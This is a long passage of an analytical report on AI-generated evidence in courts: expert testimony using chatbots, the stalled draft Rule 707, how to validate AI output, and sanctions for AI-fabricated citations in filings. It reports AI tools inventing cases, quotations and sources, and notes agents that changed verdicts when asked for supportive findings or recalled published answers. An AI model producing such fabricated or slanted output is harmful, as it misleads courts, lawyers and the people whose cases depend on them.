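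Panitch Schwarze concludes more broadly that damages experts should not rely on AI-generated outputs at all. The ruling doesn't go that far, but it leaves open how much an expert must understand about the tool. Requiring experts to explain the algorithm would exclude most work by large language models, because nobody can currently trace in full why a model produced one figure and not another. If experts only had to test the output, they could run the tool on cases with known answers and report how often it failed. Andrews's objection that nobody could test the score fits this second standard better, and judges are already supposed to consider error rates under *Daubert*. Andrews did not have to choose between the standards, because the NuVasive expert offered neither an explanation nor a test.

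### A full explanation and no check

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and social media, submitted a declaration supporting a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to harm candidates or sway elections. The declaration, which he drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The people challenging the law noticed the fabricated material and asked the court to exclude his testimony. Hancock could explain exactly what had gone wrong.

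Hancock then explained in detail how he had written the declaration and how the errors got in. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called his explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible". She accepted that he had made an innocent mistake and did not dispute that he was qualified, but she excluded the whole declaration and would not consider a corrected version.

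The judge was most troubled that Hancock typically validates citations with reference software when he writes academic articles, but had not done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. A note that someone had looked up each reference would have helped Hancock more than his careful reconstruction afterwards.

Exclusion was a severe response to three bad references. Hancock stood by every proposition in the declaration, and Provinzino was willing to assume that they were accurate. She could have struck the affected passages and let the other side attack the rest. She excluded the whole declaration because judges rely on sworn statements being true, and because fabricated sources waste the opponent's and the court's time. She also had more freedom than at trial. The dispute was over a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the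 law, and judges apply the rules of evidence less formally at that stage. Provinzino declined to carry out a full *Daubert* analysis and looked instead at the witness's competence, personal knowledge and credibility. The ruling is therefore mainly about whether she could trust Hancock, and offers less guidance on when a false citation makes an opinion unreliable under Rule 702.

The exclusion did little harm to the state's case. Provinzino admitted another professor's declaration on similar subjects. Brewster notes in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* that Provinzino imposed no further penalty and still refused the injunction.

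A federal court in California was more lenient four months later, in a copyright suit by music publishers against Anthropic. Anthropic's side had used the company's own model, Claude, to format the citations in an expert's declaration, and one came out with a false title and authors. The judge called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* recounts, and did not see how a manual check could have missed it. She struck only the paragraph that contained it, but said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. Dyer and colleagues attribute the lighter penalty to the link in the citation, which led to a real article that readers could still check, whereas Hancock had cited two articles that did not exist.

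In a 2026 case in western Washington, a federal judge excluded an expert under Rule 702 after finding that false citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) reports that the citations came from two AI tools that the plaintiff's lawyer claimed not to know how to use, though she eventually conceded she had a role in preparing the expert reports. The experts apparently did not verify the citations. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, brought by a nurse who said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. It reports that the judge also granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and permanently dismissed the suit.

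The Washington ruling makes it harder to dismiss *Kohls* as a product of the looser rules at the injunction stage. The failure in Washington was also more basic than in *Kohls*, where Hancock had written his own declaration and could defend its substance. A lawyer with a stake in the outcome had helped prepare the Washington experts' supposedly independent reports, and there was apparently no sign that the experts had checked the sources cited in them. Even if every citation had been real, the opponent would have had good reason to ask how much of the opinion was the expert's own.

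### Why the order of events mattered

A court allowed Mark Lehnert to testify as an expert even though he had consulted ChatGPT. He was the expert for Joseph Ferlito, who was hit in the face when the head of his splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, came off as he hung it up. Lehnert thought the design was defective because only adhesive held the head to the handle. He thought the manufacturer should have drilled a small hole through both and inserted a metal pin. After he finished his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and its answer agreed with his. The seller, Harbor Freight, argued that his use of ChatGPT was one reason his opinion was unreliable.

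In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.*, Brown (2025) refused to exclude Lehnert's expert testimony. The judge saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgment, because Lehnert had written down his conclusion before consulting it and had drawn on decades of experience joining different materials. Lehnert testified that he was "quite amazed" when ChatGPT agreed, and that he had not relied on it.

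The order mattered because Lehnert could not have taken his opinion from an answer he received after forming it. Without the ChatGPT exchange, his opinion would still have all its support, including his experience and several mauls already on sale with the pin he recommended. Under questioning, he could explain his reasoning without mentioning the tool. If he had asked ChatGPT first, he might have struggled to tell which parts of the idea were his own. The judge would then have had to consider whether the tool was reliable, and there was no evidence on that.

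But Ranson had also used Copilot as a cross-check, and that did not protect him. Without the chatbot, Lehnert still had a plausible opinion with visible support, while Ranson had a calculation that started from the wrong year. Ranson's side also had to prove a loss and needed his number to be right, whereas anyone could see the design of Lehnert's pin in a shop.

A chatbot's agreement of this kind deserves little weight in the expert's favour, and Brown gave it none. Lehnert had asked about a hammer, which is not quite the same tool. More importantly, an expert who gets an unwelcome answer can rephrase the question or leave the answer out of his report. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Lehnert did either, but a chatbot's agreement deserves much more weight if the expert can show that he asked once and would have reported a disagreement.

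The evidence for the order of events was also fairly weak. Brown relied on Lehnert's testimony that he had finished the report before he opened ChatGPT. Lehnert had included ChatGPT in his list of things he had consulted, which suggests he was being candid. A dated draft and a dated copy of the chat would have let Harbor Freight check the sequence for itself. An expert who plans to test a conclusion with AI can save the draft first with almost no effort.

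### Did the judges object to AI itself?

A 2023 bankruptcy ruling comes closest to an objection to AI authorship. In the case of Celsius Network, a failed cryptocurrency lender, an expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had generated within 72 hours on his instructions. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes the judge's findings. The expert testified that a human author would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report, and he had spent longer reading this one than the AI had spent producing it. The judge found the report unreliable and excluded it, in the blog's view because AI wrote it.

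That may be right, but the hours suggest a more specific problem. A report that would take a person 1,000 hours contains many choices about which data to use, what to assume and what to leave out. An expert who receives it three days later can hardly have made most of them. He could have reviewed them afterwards, but he would need to show that he did so carefully, and spending the time it takes to read 172 pages is not much evidence of that.

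The other judges mostly accepted the use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explicitly declined to fault Hancock for using it in research, and Brown quoted that passage when he let Lehnert testify. Andrews made the same basic demand of an expert whose comparison came from conversations. Schopf is a partial exception because he required disclosure and a hearing specifically for AI evidence, but his main complaint was also that Ranson could not explain what he had done.

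The judges therefore objected, roughly, to experts who could not account for their AI use, but *Kohls* does not quite fit. Hancock accounted for his use very well and lost anyway, because he had not checked the result. His case also shows the limits of the common advice, given by Dyer and colleagues, that experts keep a record of their AI tools, prompts and outputs. Such a record would have helped Ranson answer the questions he was asked about Copilot, but it would not have explained Derwent's algorithm or justified the equal weights in IPlytics. A complete log of Hancock's chat would have shown only where the false references came from, which he admitted. He lacked evidence of a check made independently of the model. Provinzino seems to have recognised this when she suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output.

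These rulings are also a skewed sample, since judges can consider only the AI use that is discovered. In a Utah case over medical billing, the plaintiff's side learned only at the deposition that its own expert had drafted his report with ChatGPT, according to Dyer and colleagues. The report was apparently full of misquotations, and the suit ended before the judge decided whether to exclude him. Other experts may get to testify at trial, like the one in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. An expert whose AI tool chose poor data or a convenient method but cited only real articles would be much harder to catch than Hancock was.

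## Should AI output be admitted as evidence when no expert explains it?

Lawyers could question Ranson about Copilot because he had put his name to an opinion. Suppose instead that the scanner maker in the earlier damages example drops its expert and has its bookkeeper present a printout in which an AI tool values the lost company at $50 million. The bookkeeper can testify to what she typed and what the tool returned, but she can't defend the choice of comparable companies and doesn't claim to. It is unclear whether Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, applies to her evidence.

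The federal committee on evidence rules drafted a new rule, Rule 707, on admitting AI output that no expert explains. It published one version in August 2025, rewrote it in May 2026 and then held it back. It may never adopt either version.

### The gap in the rules

AI output can face an easier test for admission when no expert vouches for it than when one does. A party can offer a machine's output through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button", as Furman puts it, or through a written certificate with no witness. The judge may then ask only whether the evidence is authentic. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for proof that the system "produces an accurate result", but the judge has to find only that a reasonable jury could believe that it does. If an expert presents the output, Rule 702 applies, and the party must persuade the judge that the method is more likely than not reliable.

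*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an extreme example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin looks for a solution in the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements. Furman's committee thinks this rule probably doesn't apply, because it exists to protect cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

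The real cases are less striking. Capra, the committee's Reporter, collected several in a memo for the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman who was not getting her mail mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not say how an AirTag works, but she had tried it once on a delivery to her brother, and the appeals court accepted her testimony as a sufficient foundation. Capra fears that judges will treat AI the same way. But an AirTag's output is a location, not an opinion, so Rule 707 might not have covered it.

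In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages with only a general certificate about where the files came from. Defence experts thought AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without more proof of accuracy, so the existing rules worked, although Capra thinks it risky to rely on authenticity rules to screen such evidence. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued over his arrest after St. Louis police jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match, but his suit did not concern the use of the match at a trial.

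These cases don't show that juries often hear unexplained AI opinions, but they may understate the problem because most federal prosecutions end in guilty pleas before a judge rules on the evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing such evidence.

### The two drafts

The published text was two sentences long. The redraft has five parts.

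| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated evidence", undefined | A "product of artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards goals that people set |
| Trigger | A party offers the output without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness testified to it | The same |
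| Standard | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same four requirements, written out, with the burden expressly on the proponent |
| Expert | Nothing in the text | The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice | Nothing in the text | The proponent must give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |
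| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The clause about experts requires the expert only to satisfy the judge before trial, so the jury might still see only the printout. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who proposed the rule, assumed that the word "provide" was chosen deliberately and that an expert would not always have to testify in person. The committee considered also requiring an expert at trial, but members preferred this version. In the accompanying note, they suggest that the judge consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That would help a little, but the supplier in the scanner case could still question only the bookkeeper in front of the jury.

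Under the new note, judges should also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Robert Thies, a lawyer, had suggested almost the same wording in his comment on the first draft. This guidance would give a firm a reason to save its AI records before any dispute begins, which Rule 702 does not expressly do. However, the guidance appears only in the note, and Lawyers for Civil Justice, another commenter, had objected to the first draft partly on the ground that a note cannot control the text of a rule.

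### Who wanted the rule, and why

The committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department, whose prosecutors offer machine evidence in many cases, has opposed draft Rule 707 throughout. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the department cast the only vote against publishing the draft. In a later letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. It also thought the rule premature, expected disputes over its vague terms, and worried that a party might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI and one to give the opinion. Written testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts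 (2026), likewise called it improbable that anyone would offer such technical evidence without an expert.

Roth replied that lawyers already dispute software at *Daubert* hearings whenever an expert relies on it, and that Rule 707 would only stop a party from avoiding that dispute by leaving the expert out. Her argument is stronger on principle. The department's representative said in May that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to manage testimony, but they may also choose not to. *Jackson v. NuVasive* shows that an expert who can't account for a tool already risks exclusion, so the worry about two experts would exist without Rule 707. The department's stronger point is how few real examples anyone has found.

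Many critics focused on the term "machine-generated". The American Association for Justice, which mostly represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the term covers every imaginable machine, from household appliances to phones. It also found Rule 702's requirements hard to apply to AI and wanted the committee to return to an earlier draft aimed directly at machine learning. Capra answered that the rule covers only output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. He was right about the text, but so many lawyers misread it that changing the term was sensible.

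The New York City Bar Association supported the rule and proposed limiting it to machines that draw inferences rather than take measurements. Owens and Roth made a similar distinction with Cellebrite, software that extracts data from phones. A copy of a phone's contents may need no expert to explain it, but a program that concludes which contacts matter most is doing an analyst's work. On this approach, an expert would have to explain an AI tool's choice of comparable warehouse sales, but not a list of sales copied from a public register.

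The sharpest disagreement was over whether the rule should require an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union strongly favoured the rule but wanted it to include that requirement. It wrote that prosecutors often call police officers who know only that they used a tool as they were trained to. It also argued that lawyers can't question documents, which often come from the company that sells the tool. The New York City Bar also wanted an expert in every case, along with new disclosure duties in the civil and criminal procedure rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the rule's goals but opposed the draft because it thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. It argued that the "more likely than not" standard suits witnesses whom lawyers can cross-examine, so a non-expert presenting a computer's output should have to meet a higher standard.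 The American College of Trial Lawyers was content with the published text and its note, and saw no need yet for a more expansive rule.

The redraft moves towards the ACLU's position but keeps an exception. Capra justifies the exception by predicting that people will find more ways to validate AI output without an expert, so an absolute requirement would not last.

### Can testing replace an explanation?

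That exception depends on whether a good enough test record can make up for a process nobody can explain. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney take up this problem in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), which Capra's memo excerpts at length. An explanation that a court could use, they argue, has to meet three requirements:

- Fidelity: it reflects, reasonably well, what the system actually did.
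- Understandability: the person who receives it can follow it.
- Sufficiency: it is detailed enough to justify this output for this purpose.

A spreadsheet formula can be clear, detailed and faithful to how the result was calculated. An AI tool's explanation of why it chose the six companies may be clear and detailed but not reflect how it actually chose them. A full record of the model's internal arithmetic would be faithful, but no judge could follow it.

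Feigenson and Carney accept that no expert can say exactly how some AI models reach their findings, but they think independent testing could justify admitting those findings. They borrow a comparison from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Most people would rather board a carefully maintained aircraft that has completed 100 safe flights, but has no guaranteed explanation of its safety, than one that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe. Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, made a similar point in remarks reported in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. If no witness can explain how a machine learns, he said, that "doesn't mean it's not reliable".

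Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Machines Like Me* (2024), although they had stated the same three requirements in the same words. They would admit AI evidence only if the judge can follow the method from the data to the conclusion. One of their examples is a system that learned to recognise photographs of horses by relying on a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. The system would still have earned an excellent score on a test that used more photographs from the same collection.

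The aircraft comparison also overstates how much testing can show. Anyone can see whether a plane has landed safely, but a wrong valuation looks like a right one until somebody establishes the correct figure. Even 100 safe flights in a row can't rule out a crash rate that no airline would accept, since an aircraft that crashed on 3% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 100.

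Even so, testing is probably a better basis than explanation for admitting the output of tools that do one narrow task many times, such as matching faces or valuing ordinary houses, because people can count the tool's errors and its explanations may not be faithful. Testing is much less useful for a one-off opinion about what would have happened. A study could compare a tool's figures with the prices companies sold for, but nobody can observe what the scanner maker would have been worth if the supplier's parts had worked. Someone therefore has to check the listed companies, the figures and the reasoning directly. Defending the result takes expertise, which is a good argument for ordinarily requiring an expert.

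The redraft's note leans toward requiring an explanation. Under it, a judge should usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain. The proponent can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate, but must also show "through an expert" how the system was trained. The phrase "through an expert" was not in the earlier note, and it seems to make the exception for proof without an expert of little use for large language models, the systems that are hardest to explain.

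### What a validation study would have to show

Feigenson and Carney wrote in 2025 that nobody yet appeared to have tested a generative model to a standard that would satisfy *Daubert*. They thought courts should probably exclude output without credible test data even if someone could explain it. A general accuracy score would not be enough, because the test in the committee's note is whether the process has worked in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case.

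A tool's average error can be much lower than its error on the type of case in dispute. Suppose a vendor tests its valuation tool on 1,000 past sales and reports an average error of 5%. Of those sales, 950 were offices, where the average error was 4%, and 50 were warehouses, where it was 24%. The 5% figure is correct, but a bank that uses the tool on a $2.4 million warehouse should expect an error of nearly $600,000. For facial recognition, the relevant error rate is how often the tool picks the wrong person when the photograph is as poor as the one in the case. The database also matters; in *Gatlin*, it came from traffic tickets and consisted largely of people of colour.

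A useful study for the warehouse would therefore report results for warehouses separately and include enough of them to give a stable error rate. It would use sales that the model had not seen in training, since some of the agents Bertran and colleagues tested recalled a published answer instead of working it out. The testers would use the same version and settings as the valuer, and a similarly worded request. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a request for supportive findings could change an agent's verdict, so a low error rate with neutral wording is little evidence of a low error rate with slanted wording. The testers should also report every test they ran and whether the errors tended to be too high or too low. Ideally, they would have no stake in the result. Roth asked the committee to consider whether outsiders can get research licences to test a system, and the redraft's note now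 includes this.

The study should also include repeated runs of the same prompt. The New York City Bar asked whether judges would treat a language model as inherently unreliable because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The judge in *Matter of Weber* came close to doing so. A study could compare this variation with the usual differences between experts. If 100 runs stay within 1% of one another, and competent valuers commonly differ by 5%, the model's variation hardly matters.

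Even an excellent study shows only that the tool can do the job, not that the bookkeeper entered the right profit figure or used the version the researchers tested. Thies wanted proponents to identify the data, the settings, the person who ran the system and any changes to the output. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the study's error rate applies to the printout.

### Where the rule stands

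In May 2026, committee members unanimously agreed to keep discussing the redraft, but they wanted advice from technologists and practising lawyers before seeking more public comment. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees their work, left the rule with them for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's next meeting is scheduled for 15 October in Boston (notice reproduced in Govly, 2026). According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, that month's symposium is meant to decide whether draft Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

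Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles include the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee could still keep the text in reserve, as it has considered doing with the deepfake draft. But Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Ontario, by contrast, is preparing civil rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). For some years yet, whether the bookkeeper needs an expert in a US federal court will depend on her judge.

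## What do the fabricated-citation cases show about checking sources?

Rule 707 may never take effect, but judges have not needed a new rule to punish lawyers who file citations that AI made up. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their firm's subscription gave them little access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about invented material, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written and which cited more fake cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge ChatGPT had named as an author of the fake opinions.

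Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling, with a watermark to warn readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then added the full text of the fake case, with links to the citations in it. They fixed this within days, but in the meantime a lawyer could have found *Varghese* in a trusted database and reasonably thought it was real.

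### What a signature promises

In federal trial courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have, or probably will have, evidentiary support. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. A careless lawyer can break this rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

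Rule 11 does not govern appeals. Appeal judges can instead order a lawyer to pay the other side's costs and fees for a frivolous appeal, or discipline a lawyer for conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar". They also have inherent powers, which no statute grants, to protect their own proceedings. These allow a wider range of penalties, including fines, but the judges must first find bad faith or something close to it (Bush, 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*).

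The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing ethical duties apply to AI. It is advisory, though courts cite it. Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the opinion's view that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task." That makes sense for a quick summary of a long contract. The opinion is firmer about court filings, and tells lawyers to review the citations and correct any misstatements of law before they file. A California appeals court went further in *Noland* (2025), holding that lawyers should file no citation they have not personally read and verified. Federal appeals judges have since quoted *Noland* repeatedly.

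These duties apply with or without AI. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whoever or whatever produced it. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges in *Whiting* sanctioned the lawyers without expressly finding that they had used AI.

### Three appeals and their penalties

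Heather Hersh, a Texas lawyer, was defending a colleague whom a trial judge had ordered to pay about $33,000 for suing without investigating his client's claims. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 invented quotations in Hersh's reply brief and five other serious misstatements. In one, she claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had upheld. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges checked the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She then admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments, which the judges did not believe. They fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been open with them.

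In *Whiting*, Bush's panel found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, counting only the clear ones. The brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* for the claim that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain kind of penalty. The volume and page numbers given lead to an unfair-competition case from another court. A real *Jones v. Hamilton County* exists, with a different date and number, but in it the judges upheld that kind of penalty. A hurried checker could have searched for either the name or the number and found a real case.

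The judges ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply a copy of every authority they had cited, highlight the passages they had quoted, and explain how they had checked them. Irion and Egli refused and called the order void because the court's clerk had signed it. They had to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double its costs.

In the asylum case *LNU*, Mike Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. Law graduates without licences had written the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer at the firm had read the cases. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then filed a correction that called them typographical errors and replaced them with real cases with similar names. "Eduardo v. Garland" became *Udo v.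 Garland*, and "Lay v. Holder" became *Lai v. Holder*.

The replacements didn't support Sethi's points either. He had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. The judges in *Udo* mention such reports once, to note that the ones in an earlier case had little value as evidence. The lawyers in *Mata* had answered questions about fabricated citations with more fabrications, whereas Sethi substituted real cases, which would have passed a second check for existence. The Ninth Circuit inferred that he and Rounds had looked for the nearest real names to hide where the errors came from. Rounds also denied three times at the hearing that anyone had used AI, before conceding it was possible. The judges fined both men $2,500 and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

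The penalties seem to have more to do with how the lawyers behaved after the bad citations were discovered than with how many there were. Hersh's brief had 21 listed problems and cost her $2,500. Irion and Egli, who also had earlier findings of dishonesty against them, paid far more for a similar number after defying the court. So neither the size of a fine nor the outcome of the case is a good measure of how badly a lawyer checked the sources. Hersh's side had already won its appeal and the asylum seekers won theirs, so in both cases the lawyer had used bad citations to support a good argument.

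### *Farris*: every source was real

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is more useful to anyone designing a check, because every authority in dispute exists. Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for leading others in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which refers to an AI tool sold with Westlaw. Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents, that CoCounsel had written a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours.

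The draft attributed one quotation to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two to earlier appeals, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. None of the quoted words appear in those sources. The judges looked for similar language elsewhere and found nothing relevant, which made an innocent mix-up unlikely.

Looking up the three citations would have revealed no problems. Searching each source for the quoted words would have shown in a few minutes that all three quotations were false. If CoCounsel had paraphrased instead, there would have been no quoted words to search for, and two false claims about the cases would have remained.

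The brief claimed that the judges in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but they had upheld it. Anyone who read the outcome would have caught that. Checking the outcome would not have exposed the problem with *Anthony*, because the judges there did set aside an increase, as the brief said. But they did so because of how the trial judge had counted under a different part of the guideline, and the defendant had conceded that he directed and supervised others. Howe had to read the reasoning and compare it with his client's case to find out that *Anthony* did not help Farris.

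Howe answered the court's questions on time, accepted full responsibility and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The judges still denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also held that citing real cases did not excuse him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The law firm Kegler Brown compared the ruling with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and found that the courts agree on the duty to verify AI-assisted work but disagree on how harshly to punish a failure.

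According to *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026), the judge in *Tercero*, an earlier California case, found two cited cases that did not exist, ten others that lacked the words quoted from them, and twelve that did not support the point they were cited for. Searching a database for each case would have caught only the two that did not exist. Elrod thinks false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases are now more usual than fake cases, which are easier to recognise.

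Someone also has to notice the fabrication, and that often depends on luck. Without the odd file name, the judges in *Farris* might have started reading with less suspicion. A footnote in the city's brief prompted the inquiry in *Whiting*. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff spotted fabricated quotations and misstated holdings in a government lawyer's brief. In *LNU*, however, the government's lawyers did not flag the fake cases in the brief they were answering. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a Mississippi fee dispute in which both sides filed AI-invented citations and the judge removed all four lawyers.

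English judges have seen the same mixture. In *Ayinde* (2025) the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor relied on research by his own client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited in that case, 18 did not exist, and many of the rest lacked the quoted words or did not support the argument. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings.

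The problem continued after the warning. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

### Why 2,334 cases cannot give an error rate

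Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. In October, Vaquill had found 2,184 cases on his database's page, 1,492 of them American. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the figure at 712 in December 2025.

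The 2,334 entries in Charlotin's database are decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many ended with a warning. By Vaquill's count of the October data, 885 of the American entries concern people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer, and only 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction. The database is also a poor guide to which tools are risky, because the tool is marked as implied or unidentified in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries.

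The count omits bad citations that nobody noticed, that a judge noticed but ignored, or that a judge handled without leaving a findable decision. Coverage of American state courts looks especially thin. In early June, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's figures with the number of cases that carry warning labels on Lexis and Westlaw. The three federal totals were fairly close, at about 720, 673 and 645. The state totals were about 340, 216 and 152. Most American cases are in state courts, so the count is probably least complete for the courts with the most bad citations.

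Even a complete count of caught filings would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people file or what share of the bad ones judges catch. Charlotin's database lists 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, a count that is consistent with very different error rates. If people filed a million AI-assisted documents and judges caught half of the bad ones, fewer than one document in a thousand was bad. If people filed 200,000 and judges caught one bad one in fifty, the rate was above 9%.

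The trend is hard to read for similar reasons. Robert counts 462, 435 and 376 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He may be right that fabricated cases are becoming rarer, but the latest figures will rise as he finds more decisions. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, and at most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 were older decisions he had only just found. The decline could also partly reflect a shift towards harder-to-spot errors like Howe's. The Ninth Circuit expects such inaccuracies to do more damage in the long run, because a reader often has to study the source to see them.

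The same caution applies to British figures. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries, but these include suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that the figures cannot show which groups make more errors.

### Reports that no judge reads

Consultants' reports usually have no opposing lawyer to check their sources. In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for an Australian government department about the computer system that penalises people on welfare benefits. According to Cole in *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate*, the A$439,000 report cited nonexistent academic papers and an invented judge, and attributed made-up quotations to a real judge, Jennifer Davies. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte then issued a corrected version disclosing its use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its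 fee.

The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. But Rudge noted that the corrected version sometimes cited several real sources for a claim where the first had cited one fake one. He inferred that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. If he is right, Deloitte made the claims first and found support for them later. Readers could check whether the new sources support those claims, and they might well, but the sources would not show how Deloitte reached its conclusions. Sethi's replacement cases had the same weakness, and they also failed to support his claims.

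Two more of the large accounting firms withdrew reports in 2026. EY withdrew one in May, after 16 of its 27 citations were found to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG followed in June, after an outside analysis found that only 5 of 45 citations checked out. These figures, which also come from Cole, combine different failures. A broken link may once have led to a good source, and a misattributed claim may be true. The figures still show that nobody had competently checked the citations before publication. In the Deloitte and KPMG cases, outsiders could check the citations only because the reports were public. A valuation in a bank's file would not normally get such scrutiny.

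### What each remedy can catch

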